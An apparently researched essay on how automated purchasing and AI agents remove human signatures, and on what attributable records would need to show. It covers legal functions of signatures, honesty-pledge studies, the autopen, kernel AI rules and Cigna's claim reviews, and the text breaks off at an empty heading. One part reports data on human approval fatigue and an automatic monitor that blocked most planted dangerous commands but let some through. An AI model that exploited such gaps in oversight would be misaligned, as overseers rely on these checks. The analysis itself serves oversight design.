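# Replacing the human signature in automated pipelines with attributable records of commitment

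## How the signature drops out of an automated process

Organisations use signatures to tie a decision to a person. When a manager signs a budget request or an engineer signs an inspection sheet, anyone can later check who made the decision. When software replaced most of the paper, a named person still clicked "approve". More recently, companies have begun to hand whole processes to agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that choose and carry out actions for a person or organisation (the agent's principal). An agent can raise a request, check it against a budget and place the order within seconds, without anyone signing at many of those steps.

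One possible replacement for the signature is an attributable commitment record, which shows who is committed to what, towards whom, under whose authority and within which limits, in a form others can check. How fully such a record can replace a signature is an open question. Purchasing is a convenient first case because its steps are familiar and, with money involved, people care who authorised them.

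### A purchase with people in it

A hospital might buy batteries for its infusion pumps in the following way. A technician notices that stocks are low, fills in a request and signs it. Her head of department checks that the budget can cover the cost and gives a sign-off, a named person's recorded approval that is required before the next step. A buyer in the purchasing office then chooses a supplier and signs the purchase order, the document that commits the hospital to buy on stated terms. When the boxes arrive, a storekeeper signs for them. Before paying, an accounts clerk compares the order, the delivery note and the invoice, which purchasing staff call three-way matching. *AI Is Automating the Job Procurement Was Never Supposed to Have* (Global Supply Chain Council and Lehman, 2026) reports that software companies are now trying to automate chores such as three-way matching, raising purchase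 orders and chasing approvals.

The paperwork slows people down, but it also helps prevent unauthorised spending. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, lets customers block any software subscription that lacks a valid purchase order, because the order shows that somebody has authorised the spending and identifies the cost centre that will pay. Many organisations also require different people to sign different steps, so that nobody can order goods with money they released themselves.

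The signatures in this chain serve two purposes. The buyer who signs the purchase order gives an assent signature, agreeing on the hospital's behalf to be bound by the order. The storekeeper who signs the delivery note only vouches that the batteries were delivered. His is a certification signature, by which the signer vouches that something is true, that someone has reviewed it, or that it meets a standard. The head of department does some of each, since she releases the money and also vouches that it is there. If the assent is missing, the parties may argue over whether they have a deal, whereas a missing certification may leave them with a valid deal for goods that nobody checked. Automation can remove either signature and leave the other in place. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) describes companies where an agent may make the purchase unaided, but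 the IT department must still review the seller's data practices.

### The same purchase at 02:14

Now suppose the hospital tells a software purchasing agent to buy 400 device batteries by Friday from three approved suppliers, at no more than $30 each and $12,000 in all. At 02:14 the agent orders 400 at $29.50 each, or $11,800 in all, and no person looks at the order.

The technician's signed request has become an instruction that someone typed into a chat window or a settings page. That system may well store the person's name, but nothing attaches the name to the order. The budget sign-off has become a comparison between two numbers: 11,800 is less than 12,000, so the order goes ahead. Somebody chose the figure of $12,000 at some point, and nobody approved this particular spending. The buyer's signature has gone altogether. The agent sends the order straight to the supplier's system through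 an API, a channel by which one program calls another. AWS (2026) opened a channel of this sort in May, through which a customer's software can accept sellers' offers and update purchase orders. On the hospital's side, what remains might look like this:

```
02:14  purchasing-svc  ORDER_CREATED  qty=400  unit=29.50  total=11800.00
```

The name in that line belongs to a service account, a login that an organisation creates for a program. Other programs and the staff who maintain them may use the same login. If the agent also files the request, runs the budget check and later pays the invoice, "purchasing-svc" appears at every step where the hospital used to require different people. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that giving one agent access to email, purchasing and payments can collapse decades of financial controls into a single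 identity.

This matters mainly when there is a dispute, such as when the finance office refuses to pay the invoice for the batteries and the supplier insists on payment.

The log line gives the name of the account that placed the order. To establish who authorized it, the hospital has to trace the account to the agent, the agent to the instruction, and the instruction to a member of staff who was entitled to give it. The line contains the price but not the spending caps, so a reader cannot tell whether $11,800 was within bounds. If the cap had been $10,000 that night and someone raised it to $12,000 the next morning, the line would look the same. Knowing who caused the order also doesn't settle who must answer for it, because the person who typed the instruction, the manager who set the cap and the department that runs the agent could each say that one of the others was responsible.

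Researchers who work on access control have reached a similar list from the technical side. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that when software uses tools on someone's behalf, the user who requested the task, the actor that chose the action, the system that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. Knowing which credential the software used therefore establishes very little, so they also want to know whose authority it exercised, for what task, through which chain of delegation, under what constraints and with what evidence for a later audit. Zhang (2026) argued in February in *Right to History* that no existing system could give cryptographic proof of what an agent did, who authorised it and whether it stayed within its bounds, and set out to build one that could.

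### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

"Cryptographic proof" relies on a few tools that appear in nearly every proposal in this area. The 02:14 order serves as the example message.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a message. The widely used SHA-256 function turns any text, whether one order or ten years of orders, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same value, but changing $29.50 to $29.51 produces a value with no visible relation to the old one. It should also be infeasible to find two different orders with the same hash. Cryptographers call this property collision resistance. It is assumed rather than proven, and Zhang lists it among the premises of the proposed system. If the supplier recorded the hash at 02:14, the hospital cannot later alter the price in its copy without creating a detectable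 mismatch. But anyone with the text can compute its hash, so the hash does not show who computed it, and a person who rewrites the order and controls every copy of the hash can compute a new one to match.

A key pair supplies the missing owner. It consists of a secret key, which the hospital keeps to itself, and a mathematically linked public key, which it gives to anyone who asks. Nobody should be able to work out the secret key from the public one.

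To sign the order, the hospital's software computes the order's hash and combines it with the secret key. The result is a digital signature, which the hospital sends with the order. The supplier computes the hash of the order it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches that hash.

Here is an example of how this can work, using small numbers and a scheme called RSA. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the secret key is 7, and the hash of the order is 4.

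- The hospital raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. That is the signature.
- The supplier raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 4. That matches the hash, so the signature is good.

If someone had changed the price in transit, the supplier would have computed a different hash, say 9, and the check would have failed. Two orders could both hash to 4 in this toy version, but real hashes are far too long for such a coincidence, and real schemes also pad the hash before signing it. Anyone can break the toy version by factoring 33 into 3 and 11 and computing the secret key from those factors. Real RSA keys commonly use a number more than 600 digits long, which is impractical to factor.

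The supplier still needs to know that the public key is the hospital's and not a thief's. It can check this with a certificate, a short statement that a given public key belongs to a given organisation until a given date. A certificate authority, a body whose business is checking such identities, signs the certificate with its own secret key. The supplier's software holds a list of authorities whose public keys it accepts, much as a web browser does.

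If the digital signature passes every check, the supplier knows that whoever controlled the hospital's secret key signed an order for 400 batteries at $29.50, and that the order hasn't changed since. If the key is stored on the purchasing server, the signer may be the agent. The checks give the same result whether or not a buyer read the order first. So although a digital signature shares its name with the ink kind, it is a technique that people can use to assent, to certify, or to do neither.

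### How far agents already act without approval

Unattended orders like the hospital's are no longer hypothetical, at least for software. In November 2026 Shao reported that Amazon was rolling out agents for AWS Marketplace, its shop for business software. Companies can set a budget for certain products and write rules for which purchases go to a person. Matt Yanchyshyn, the AWS vice president in charge, gave the example of an agent that needs a login service for a website it is building. He said it should be able to start a free trial, and perhaps pay for a month, without waiting for a product manager who may not know which service to choose anyway. Buyers are responsible for setting the guardrails and can send every purchase to a person. Bill Fitzgerald of Vanta, which sells compliance software, expects full autonomy for small, frequent purchases and a person in every deal of seven figures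 or more. The hospital's $11,800 battery order is well below that threshold.

Other vendors automate more of the purchasing process. Lagonsin (2026), in *Levelpath launches Ranger AI for autonomous procurement*, reports that Levelpath launched a product in October that it says can run purchasing from the first request to payment, with human oversight of selected decisions. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that agents are already negotiating terms with suppliers and closing deals. These reports are better evidence of what the products allow than of how many customers have let an agent buy overnight.

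Most of the available measurements come from programming. Figures from 2025 suggest that agents ran only briefly without human intervention. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in live or pilot use across many industries, and found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' own professional networks, and the field changes a lot in a year. But in interviews, teams said they deliberately gave up capability to keep control, and that reason may well persist.

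By early 2026, people who were used to their AI agent gave it more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which at that time asked for permission before each action by default. New users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still watching it. They had replaced approval beforehand with intervention afterwards, which is a reasonable way to supervise but does not produce a signature for each step. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that outside customers had built on Anthropic's models, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. An Anthropic model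 made these classifications, and about half of the actions were software engineering.

In August Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In this mode a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones, so the user no longer has to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that users were approving 97% of permission prompts, many of them probably by reflex. The company also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, the organisers replaced one prompt with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The rate at which people blocked the command also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

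Anthropic has an interest in that result, and the testers may have been careless because they were working in a sandbox rather than on code they cared about. But the decline over a session is harder to attribute to the setting, and it fits what others describe. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call it approval fatigue, in which users who face one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. They conclude that designers should do much more to support the human overseer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at set points, chosen according to the action's risk and reversibility.

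Some evidence suggests that people do better with fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. A rejection does not prove careful reading, but it suggests that the user formed a view.

Per-action approval is still in use. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in the terminal and in one popular code editor now start in auto mode on every plan, but organisations that use the product's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in manual mode. Unattended runs launched by a script also start in manual mode, and the software then refuses any action that needs approval unless the organisation has arranged for the approval some other way, most simply with a rule that someone wrote in advance. Similarly,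 if a person approved the order that an agent places at 02:14, they did so earlier, when they set the agent's limits.

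## What a signature does

Approving an order by setting a limit in advance may not achieve everything that signing the order did. Lawyers have drawn up several lists of what signatures do, mostly with contracts in mind, so the lists cover assent signatures better than certification signatures.

### Evidence, caution and channelling

The best-known list comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. His 1941 article "Consideration and Form" is about why courts enforce some promises and not others. Part of his answer was that legal formalities, such as a seal or a written document, have three uses.

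One use of a signature is to provide evidence. If two parties disagree, a formality like this helps a court establish that they made a deal and what its terms were. If the supplier invoices the hospital for $31 a battery, the hospital can produce the signed order at $29.50. Formalities can also be spoken. In the Roman *stipulatio*, the parties said the promise aloud, and the ceremony helped them and any bystanders remember the terms.

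Fuller's second function is caution. Having to sign something makes people pause before they commit. This matters most when a promise is easy to make and expensive to keep, such as a promise to repay a brother's loan if he cannot.

The third is channelling, which means marking the point where talk becomes a binding act. A hospital buyer may discuss prices with a supplier for weeks. If both sides know that nothing is settled until she signs, they can float and withdraw offers without worrying that they have already made a deal.

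Duncan Kennedy's *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy* (2000) explains that Fuller put people's freedom to arrange their own affairs first among the considerations that contract law must balance. That helps explain why the three functions fit the buyer's signature so well, because they help people bind themselves when they mean to, and only then. They fit the storekeeper's signature less well. His signature on the delivery note is evidence, and it may make him count the boxes, but he isn't entering into an agreement.

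### What a signature is evidence of

In *The Signature in Law*, the barrister Stephen Mason distinguishes several things that a signature can help to prove. The main one, in his view, is that the signer approves the contents of the document and agrees to be bound by them. When the buyer signs the order, the supplier can show that the hospital agreed to buy 400 batteries at $29.50.

Mason separates identity from status. The name at the foot of a purchase order identifies the buyer, and the words "purchasing manager" beneath it give the capacity in which she signed. If she moved to another department last month, the signature is still hers, but she may no longer have the authority to buy.

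He also notes that some people sign to acknowledge, verify or witness a document without necessarily agreeing to be bound by it. These are certification signatures, such as the storekeeper's or that of a clerk who certifies that a photocopy is a true copy.

A signature can also help show that nobody has changed the document since it was signed. This function is called integrity. Ink signatures are rather bad at it, because a dishonest clerk can replace the first page of a two-page order and leave the signed second page alone. A digital signature on the whole order would expose the swap.

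Two more of Mason's functions mainly benefit people other than the signer. Record-keeping helps auditors and tax officials, who may want to see the terms of a purchase years later. Protection helps the other party. A supplier who receives a hand-signed order has some assurance of who sent it and that the sender paid attention to what it said. Electronic signatures seem less reassuring. Eileen Chou of the University of Virginia found that people are much more likely to discount the validity of an electronic signature than of a handwritten one, according to *E-signatures less trusted than handwritten signatures* (2014).

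UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model trade laws, gave its own list of three general functions in the 1996 guide to its model law on electronic commerce: identifying a person, giving certainty that this person was personally involved in signing, and associating them with the document's content. Personal involvement is a useful addition. UNCITRAL observes that a signature can attest that someone was at a given place at a given time. For example, a courier might sign in at a hospital's loading bay. If a colleague signs the courier's name for him, the log wrongly shows that the courier was there.

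UNCITRAL worked out what purposes a paper requirement served, then asked how electronic techniques could serve them. This method, which it calls the functional-equivalent approach, also suits software agents. But the model law carries over only some of those purposes. It allows an electronic method to replace a signature if the method identifies the sender, confirms that the sender approved the content, and is as reliable as is appropriate for the purpose. UNCITRAL recognised that some formalities exist to warn people, but it left warning out of the test and let countries exempt such formalities from the law. A method can therefore pass without serving the cautionary function Fuller described.

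Signing on paper did not always require much care. UNCITRAL notes that in some countries a stamp or printed letterhead could satisfy a signature requirement, long before automatic email footers raised the same issue. It adds that a deal can meet the signature requirement and still be invalid under other law.

### What a sign-off adds inside an organisation

Sign-offs inside an organisation also serve functions that have little to do with contracts. Fuller, Mason and UNCITRAL do not list these functions, so they are inferred here from how organisations work.

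The most visible effect of a signature is that the process stops until someone signs. The hospital's order cannot go to the supplier until the head of department has released the money. Governments have long controlled spending in a similar way. *Whether the President May Sign a Bill...* (2005), from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, discusses an 1824 opinion on documents that the Secretary of the Treasury had to sign. His signature on a warrant directed the officers who acted after him. The Comptroller countersigned the warrant, the Register recorded it and the Treasurer paid.

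A sign-off also exposes a named person to consequences. If it turns out that the hospital can't afford the batteries, the head of department will have to explain why she approved them. Some forms state these consequences. *Honesty pledges* (Peer, Mazar and colleagues, 2023) quotes a declaration that the British tax authority added to the start of an online tax return, in which businesses acknowledged that false information could lead to financial penalties and prosecution. The authority credited the declaration with an extra £200 million in revenue over a 12-month trial. Because the wording combined a promise of accuracy with a threat, the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

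Finally, a sign-off gives someone the chance to refuse. Under the US Constitution, a president who approves a bill signs it, and one who does not must return it to Congress with his objections. Similarly, someone puts the request in front of the head of department and waits for her answer. Without that step, she could still object to an order, but only if she heard about it in time to interrupt it.

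Software can preserve one of these functions and lose the others. The budget check at 02:14 would have stopped an order for $12,500, so the process still had a gate. But no named person had to answer for the actual order, and nobody had an occasion to point out that the hospital already had a cupboard full of batteries. A system that attaches a manager's name to orders she never saw has the opposite problem, exposing her to blame for decisions she had no chance to refuse.

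### Whether signing makes people careful or honest

Fuller's caution is a psychological claim, so experiments can test it. Most of the relevant experiments measure honesty, which is easier to score than care.

Chou went on to study how electronic signatures affect the people who sign. *What's in a name?* (2015) reports seven studies in which common types of electronic signature failed to curb dishonesty. Pacific Standard's *The Problem With E-Signatures* describes the first, which involved 58 undergraduates. Each sat alone in a small room, rolled a 12-sided die twice and reported the total. Every point earned a raffle ticket for a $50 prize, which gave the students a reason to exaggerate. Before rolling, they signed a statement that the information they gave would be valid, half by typing their names on a laptop and half by signing on paper.

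Honest reports should average about 13. In *What's a Signature Worth?*, by Goedert, Nolan and Algrim, students who signed by hand reported an average of 12.89, and those who typed their names reported 14.97. The second figure is significantly above 13 (p = 0.03): honest rolls would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. But each group had only about 30 students, and a direct comparison of the two groups, calculated from the same figures, gives a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The students who typed their names also did the whole task on a laptop, so the computer, rather than the signature, may explain the difference.

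Some of Chou's later studies avoided the second problem by keeping everyone online. BrandKnew's *Is Your E-Signature Making You A Liar?* describes one in which more than 300 people read exam passages and reported how long they took. They had a financial incentive to claim more time and did not know that the computer was timing them. Most of those who drew their signatures with a mouse cheated (58%), but the rate was higher, between 70% and 80%, among those who ticked a box, used a PIN or typed their names. Chou attributes the difference to typical electronic signatures giving people a weaker sense of being present in the act.

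In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. They ran two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field study of 13,488 car-insurance customers who reported their odometer readings. Customers who signed at the top declared about 26,100 miles of driving on average, compared with 23,700 for those who signed at the bottom. Drivers have a reason to under-report, so the higher figure seemed to show greater honesty.

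The finding did not replicate. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six studies with 5,794 participants in total and found no effect. All five original authors were on the team. The last study repeated one of the original laboratory experiments with 1,235 people. The team also reported that the two groups of insurance customers started with odometer readings more than 15,000 miles apart, which random assignment should not produce in such a large sample. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021, after other scientists found that it relied on fabricated data.

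One of the 2020 studies also bears on Chou's work because it used the same sort of die and the same $50 prize. Some of its 444 participants reported on paper and others online, and over-reporting occurred in every condition, with averages of around 14.5 to 14.8. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that signing on paper keeps people honest, although the study did not directly repeat Chou's. Kristal and colleagues also caution that they did not have enough evidence to say whether signing is better than not signing.

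How people make a pledge may matter more than the mark they leave. Peer and colleagues ran four online studies with more than 5,000 participants, who could earn money by claiming to have solved arithmetic puzzles. Reading a pledge of honesty mostly had little effect, but copying it out by hand or keyboard reduced false claims. In one study, adding a first name or initials worked about as well as copying, even when people typed them. The effect faded with time, but repeating the pledge helped restore it. Two of the four researchers, Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely, also co-wrote the retracted paper, though this time the team registered its plans in advance and published its data.

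The details also mattered in a larger experiment. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people playing a tax game for money. Ten of the oaths raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven had no clear benefit.

A well-designed pledge can make people somewhat more honest, but the evidence that a signature alone does so is weak. Fuller meant something slightly different, the care people take before they commit themselves, which none of these experiments measured. Anthropic's test of permission prompts came closer to measuring it, and most of its paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

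### The autopen

American presidents have used the autopen, a machine that reproduces a person's signature in ink. The resulting disputes are a good test of whether the mark or the decision counts.

The Constitution requires the president to sign a bill that he approves. In 2005 the White House asked whether he could do this by telling a subordinate to apply his signature. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that he could, for example by autopen, but that it was not suggesting he could delegate the decision to approve the bill. Barack Obama later planned to have his signature affixed to a bill while he was abroad, as the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy noted in *What Does “Sign” Mean?*

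The opinion relies on a long line of precedents. An English court held in 1701 that a man could authorise someone else to write his name on a bill of exchange, with the same effect as writing it himself. In an 1824 opinion, US Attorney General William Wirt allowed a Treasury Secretary who was too ill to write normally to use a stamp, provided that the Secretary could see what was happening and nobody could slip him the wrong paper. Wirt described a signature as something that flows from the signer's assent and "is the evidence of that assent".

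In a 1917 opinion, the acting attorney general applied the same reasoning to a certification signature. The Farm Loan Commissioner had to sign a certificate on every farm loan bond, and the opinion let him have his signature engraved on batches of bonds, identified by number or some other description. He remained responsible for what the certificates said. He still had to adopt each signature as his own deliberate act and satisfy himself, before the bonds were finally issued, that the certificates were true.

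On this view the decision counts, and the mark is evidence of it. But an autopen produces the same mark whether or not the president has decided anything. In March 2025 Donald Trump claimed that pardons signed with Joe Biden's autopen were void because Biden knew nothing about them. That dispute is about what Biden decided, and examining the signatures can't settle it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) responded that, as its author understood the law, a pardon need not be signed at all. The Justice Department investigated whether Biden's aides had mishandled the device, and in March 2026 officials denied reports that it had dropped the case, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ officials say Biden autopen investigation has not closed despite reports* (2026). A report carried by TribLive (2026) describes the underlying theory, that Biden lacked the mental capacity to consent to the pardons,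 as unsubstantiated.

Doing without a signature also causes problems. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the president can grant clemency without a written document, Law360 reported, but the prisoner in the case, James Rosemond, still lost. Trump had told two of Rosemond's supporters by phone that he wanted to commute the sentence, and the court held that this had not shortened it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Remarks to Jim Brown Had No Impact on Felon’s Sentence* (2024). A signed warrant would have made it obvious whether the president was talking about clemency or granting it. This is Fuller's channelling function, which can matter even where the law requires no signature.

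The autopen cases do not imply that a person must decide on every purchase. A hospital can delegate purchasing decisions to its buyers, whereas under the opinion, the decision on a bill stays with the president. But if a machine applies the mark, anyone who relies on it needs other evidence that a person with authority made a decision, and of what that decision covered. The Farm Loan Commissioner's instructions identified the bonds, while the person who set the hospital's $12,000 cap had no particular order in mind.

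### A numbered list of functions

This list splits Fuller's evidence function into parts because a record may preserve only some of them. Functions 1 to 10 come from Fuller, Mason or UNCITRAL, with some overlapping entries merged. Functions 11 to 13 are inferred.

1. Identity: showing who signed.
2. Status: showing the role or authority in which that person signed.
3. Personal involvement: showing that the person took part in the act of signing.
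4. Assent: showing that the signer approved the content and agreed to be bound by it.
5. Certification: showing that the signer vouches for something, such as a delivery or a review.
6. Integrity: showing that nobody has changed the document since.
7. Record-keeping: preserving the terms and the time of signing for later audit.
8. Caution: making the signer stop and think.
9. Channelling: marking the point where talk becomes a binding act.
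10. Protection: giving the other party good reason to rely on the document.
11. Stopping: holding up the process until someone approves.
12. Exposure: making a named person answer for the result.
13. Refusal: giving someone a real opportunity to say no.

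## Signatures that vouch for a review

Certification is harder to hand over to software than assent. A hospital can agree in advance to be bound by whatever its purchasing agent orders, provided the order stays within set limits. But a storekeeper can't vouch for boxes before they arrive, because he has to look at them first.

Someone who signs for a delivery, an inspection or a code review claims that she looked, knows enough to judge what she saw, and will answer for it if she was wrong. Software can do much of the looking and a growing share of the judging. For example, scales linked to the purchasing system could check the weight of the battery boxes against the order, probably more reliably than a tired storekeeper. But a program has no job, licence or reputation to lose, so a person or an organisation still has to answer for the result. If that person did not look, she can honestly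 certify only something narrower, such as that the scales were accurate when she tested them last month.

### The Linux kernel's rule

The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers and every Android phone, has an unusually clear rule about signatures. Developers send changes, called patches, to the maintainers of its various parts. Each patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line with the contributor's name. By adding it, the contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that, in essence, the contributor wrote the code or otherwise has the right to submit it under the project's open-source licence.

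The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line because only humans can legally certify the statement. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that it meets the licensing requirements, add their own Signed-off-by line and take full responsibility for the contribution.

The certificate is about where the code came from, so a developer could sign it truthfully without having looked for bugs. The rule on AI assistance also makes the signer responsible for reviewing the code. Even the certificate may be hard to sign for code that a model wrote, since the signer may not know whether the model has reproduced someone else's work. Gentoo, a version of Linux, cited copyright risk among its reasons for banning AI-generated contributions in 2024, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux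 Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). NetBSD, another operating system, requires written approval from its core developers before any such code goes in.

The kernel's rule, which shipped with Linux 7.0, also introduced a separate tag for the software. A patch might end like this (the developer is invented):

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
Signed-off-by: Jane Doe <jane@example.org>
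```

The first line names the AI tool, the model version and two programs that analyse code. It records where the patch came from, and adding it doesn't vouch for anything. The second line contains the certification. Keeping the two separate lets a reader see that a model helped without mistaking the model for someone who is responsible for the patch.

Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, doubted that a tag was necessary and suggested that the patch's written description would be enough. By November 2026, the Linux kernel documentation page on AI assistants no longer had a section on the tag and referred readers elsewhere for guidance on generated content. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks for more than the tag could hold, including the prompts, the parts of the patch that the tool affected, and how the contributor tested it. Contributors are expected "to understand and to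 be able to defend everything you submit". Maintainers may reject a submission without a detailed review if the contributor can't defend it.

The rule depends heavily on trust, because a maintainer who receives a signed patch can't see whether the signer read it. But he can ask the signer to explain how the code works, which is difficult for someone who hasn't read it. It's FOSS reports that kernel maintainers agreed on the rule's main points at a summit in 2025, and that the developer Sasha Levin wrote it up without committing to enforce it. In the short discussion under Levin's patch, *README*, Jonathan Corbet, who handles the documentation, asked for the text to go in a separate file and said he would apply it if nobody objected. He later reported that nobody had.

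The newer version of the page also has instructions for AI assistants that look for bugs. An assistant must try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, list whatever it could not build or test, and never send anything itself. The stated reason is that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports. A list of what the assistant could not check is probably more useful to the person who signs than a patch that merely looks finished.

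### Stating what a signature means

A newcomer to the kernel has to look up what "Signed-off-by" certifies, whereas American drug regulation requires the meaning to appear beside the signature. The Food and Drug Administration applies Part 11 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2024), to companies that keep their required records electronically. In that part, eCFR's *Signature manifestations* requires a signed electronic record to clearly show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". These details must also appear in any version of the record that people can read.

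When two people sign the record for a batch of tablets, one as author and the other as reviewer, investigators know what to ask each of them if the batch turns out to be contaminated. The hospital's log line from 02:14 has a time but no person's name and no role such as author or reviewer.

A signer can still write "review" without having reviewed anything. But the requirement replaces a vague click with a specific statement, and the timestamps can help show when that statement is false. If one person signs a hundred long records two seconds apart, an auditor has good reason to doubt that the person read them.

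### Signatures without a review

The American health insurer Cigna faces an allegation of this kind over PxDx, an automated process it uses to decide some claims. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) summarises ProPublica's reporting that PxDx denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, and that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds reviewing each one. That comes to about 100 hours in total, compared with 50,000 hours if each review had taken ten minutes.

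Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case go ahead. But he dismissed the claims that Cigna had improperly denied benefits to the six named plaintiffs, because none of them had alleged enough facts, Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reported. He let them try again.

The case has moved slowly since. One plaintiff dropped out in August 2026, leaving two, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month the parties were still gathering evidence; Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its last corporate witness was due to testify in October, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed to finish their arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action in March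 2027, and the trial was set for November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. The litigation had not yet established how long the doctors looked or whether Cigna broke the law, and the 1.2-second figure was still a journalistic finding.

If the figure is right, a doctor can't have read a patient's file in that time. Many of the claims may have failed some simple rule and needed no medical judgement. In that case, an honest record would identify the rule and the person who approved it. A doctor's name on each denial suggests instead that a doctor made a medical judgement about each claim.

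Programmers who supervise AI agents also approve many requests very quickly. The most recent published approval rate is still Anthropic's 97% for permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* discusses an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. The two figures may come from different groups of users, so they don't establish a trend. Most prompts are for harmless commands, and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too.

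What users do to avoid the prompts is better evidence of inattention. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules for letting commands through. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules broad enough to have nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The name of this option in the software begins with "dangerously", and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as unsafe in most situations.

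### The case against adding sign-offs

When something goes wrong in an automated process, a common response is to require another person to approve each step. One argument says that this is often a mistake:

1. A sign-off makes a process safer only if the signer is able to review what they sign.
2. Beyond a certain volume, no signer can.
3. So beyond that volume, extra sign-offs give an organisation more people to blame and make it no safer.

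The first premise is a little too strong. An employee may prepare a request more carefully because someone might read it, even if nobody does. A signer who expects to answer for the result may also insist on better tests, or refuse to take on so much work. The kernel's rule could work this way, since a developer who must be able to defend every patch has a reason to send fewer. But this requires the signer to control the volume. A developer can usually choose how many patches to submit, whereas a claims doctor may have to deal with whatever the software sends.

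There is good evidence for the second premise, but volume is only part of the problem. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked fewer of the planted dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, but they missed about five in six even when they were fresh. Some may have been careless because it was only a test, and others may not have known enough to recognise the danger. Fewer prompts would not have solved either problem.

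The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much safety a second signature can add. The automatic check let 116 commands through, and the human testers blocked six of those, or about 5%. Using both together would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Of the 1,053 testers, 910 approved the command they were shown. In a real company, each of those approvals would have left a named person responsible for a dangerous action they had barely noticed.

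Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Of the sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work, and because a model graded the harm. Still, it gives no sign that manual approval was catching problems that the automatic check missed.

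The conclusion therefore seems right for rapid, routine approvals of single actions. Human review may still be useful in other forms, because an organisation can change what people review, who reviews it and how often.

### Reviewing a sample

One reply is that nobody needs to review everything. Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 100 hours on 300,000 denials. In the same time, they could have spent ten minutes on each of 600 randomly chosen denials.

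Suppose 1% of the denials, or 3,000, were wrong. The chance that a random sample of 600 contains none of them is about 0.99 to the power 600, or 0.24%. So the doctors would almost certainly have discovered that the process was making mistakes and had a fair idea of how many, which they probably could not have learned by looking at each claim for 1.2 seconds.

But the sample would have contained only about six of the 3,000 wrong denials. The other patients would have benefited only if Cigna had then stopped the process and rechecked their claims. Sampling is also poor at finding rare disasters. If one command in 10,000 would delete a company's database, a sample of 600 has about a 6% chance of including one, and the database may already be gone by the time a reviewer reaches it.

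A signer who checks a sample also has to certify the process, for example that it had a low error rate in March, because she can't vouch for any particular denial she didn't read. If the law or the insurer's own policy entitles each patient to a doctor's review, sampling does not meet that requirement.

### Getting someone else to approve

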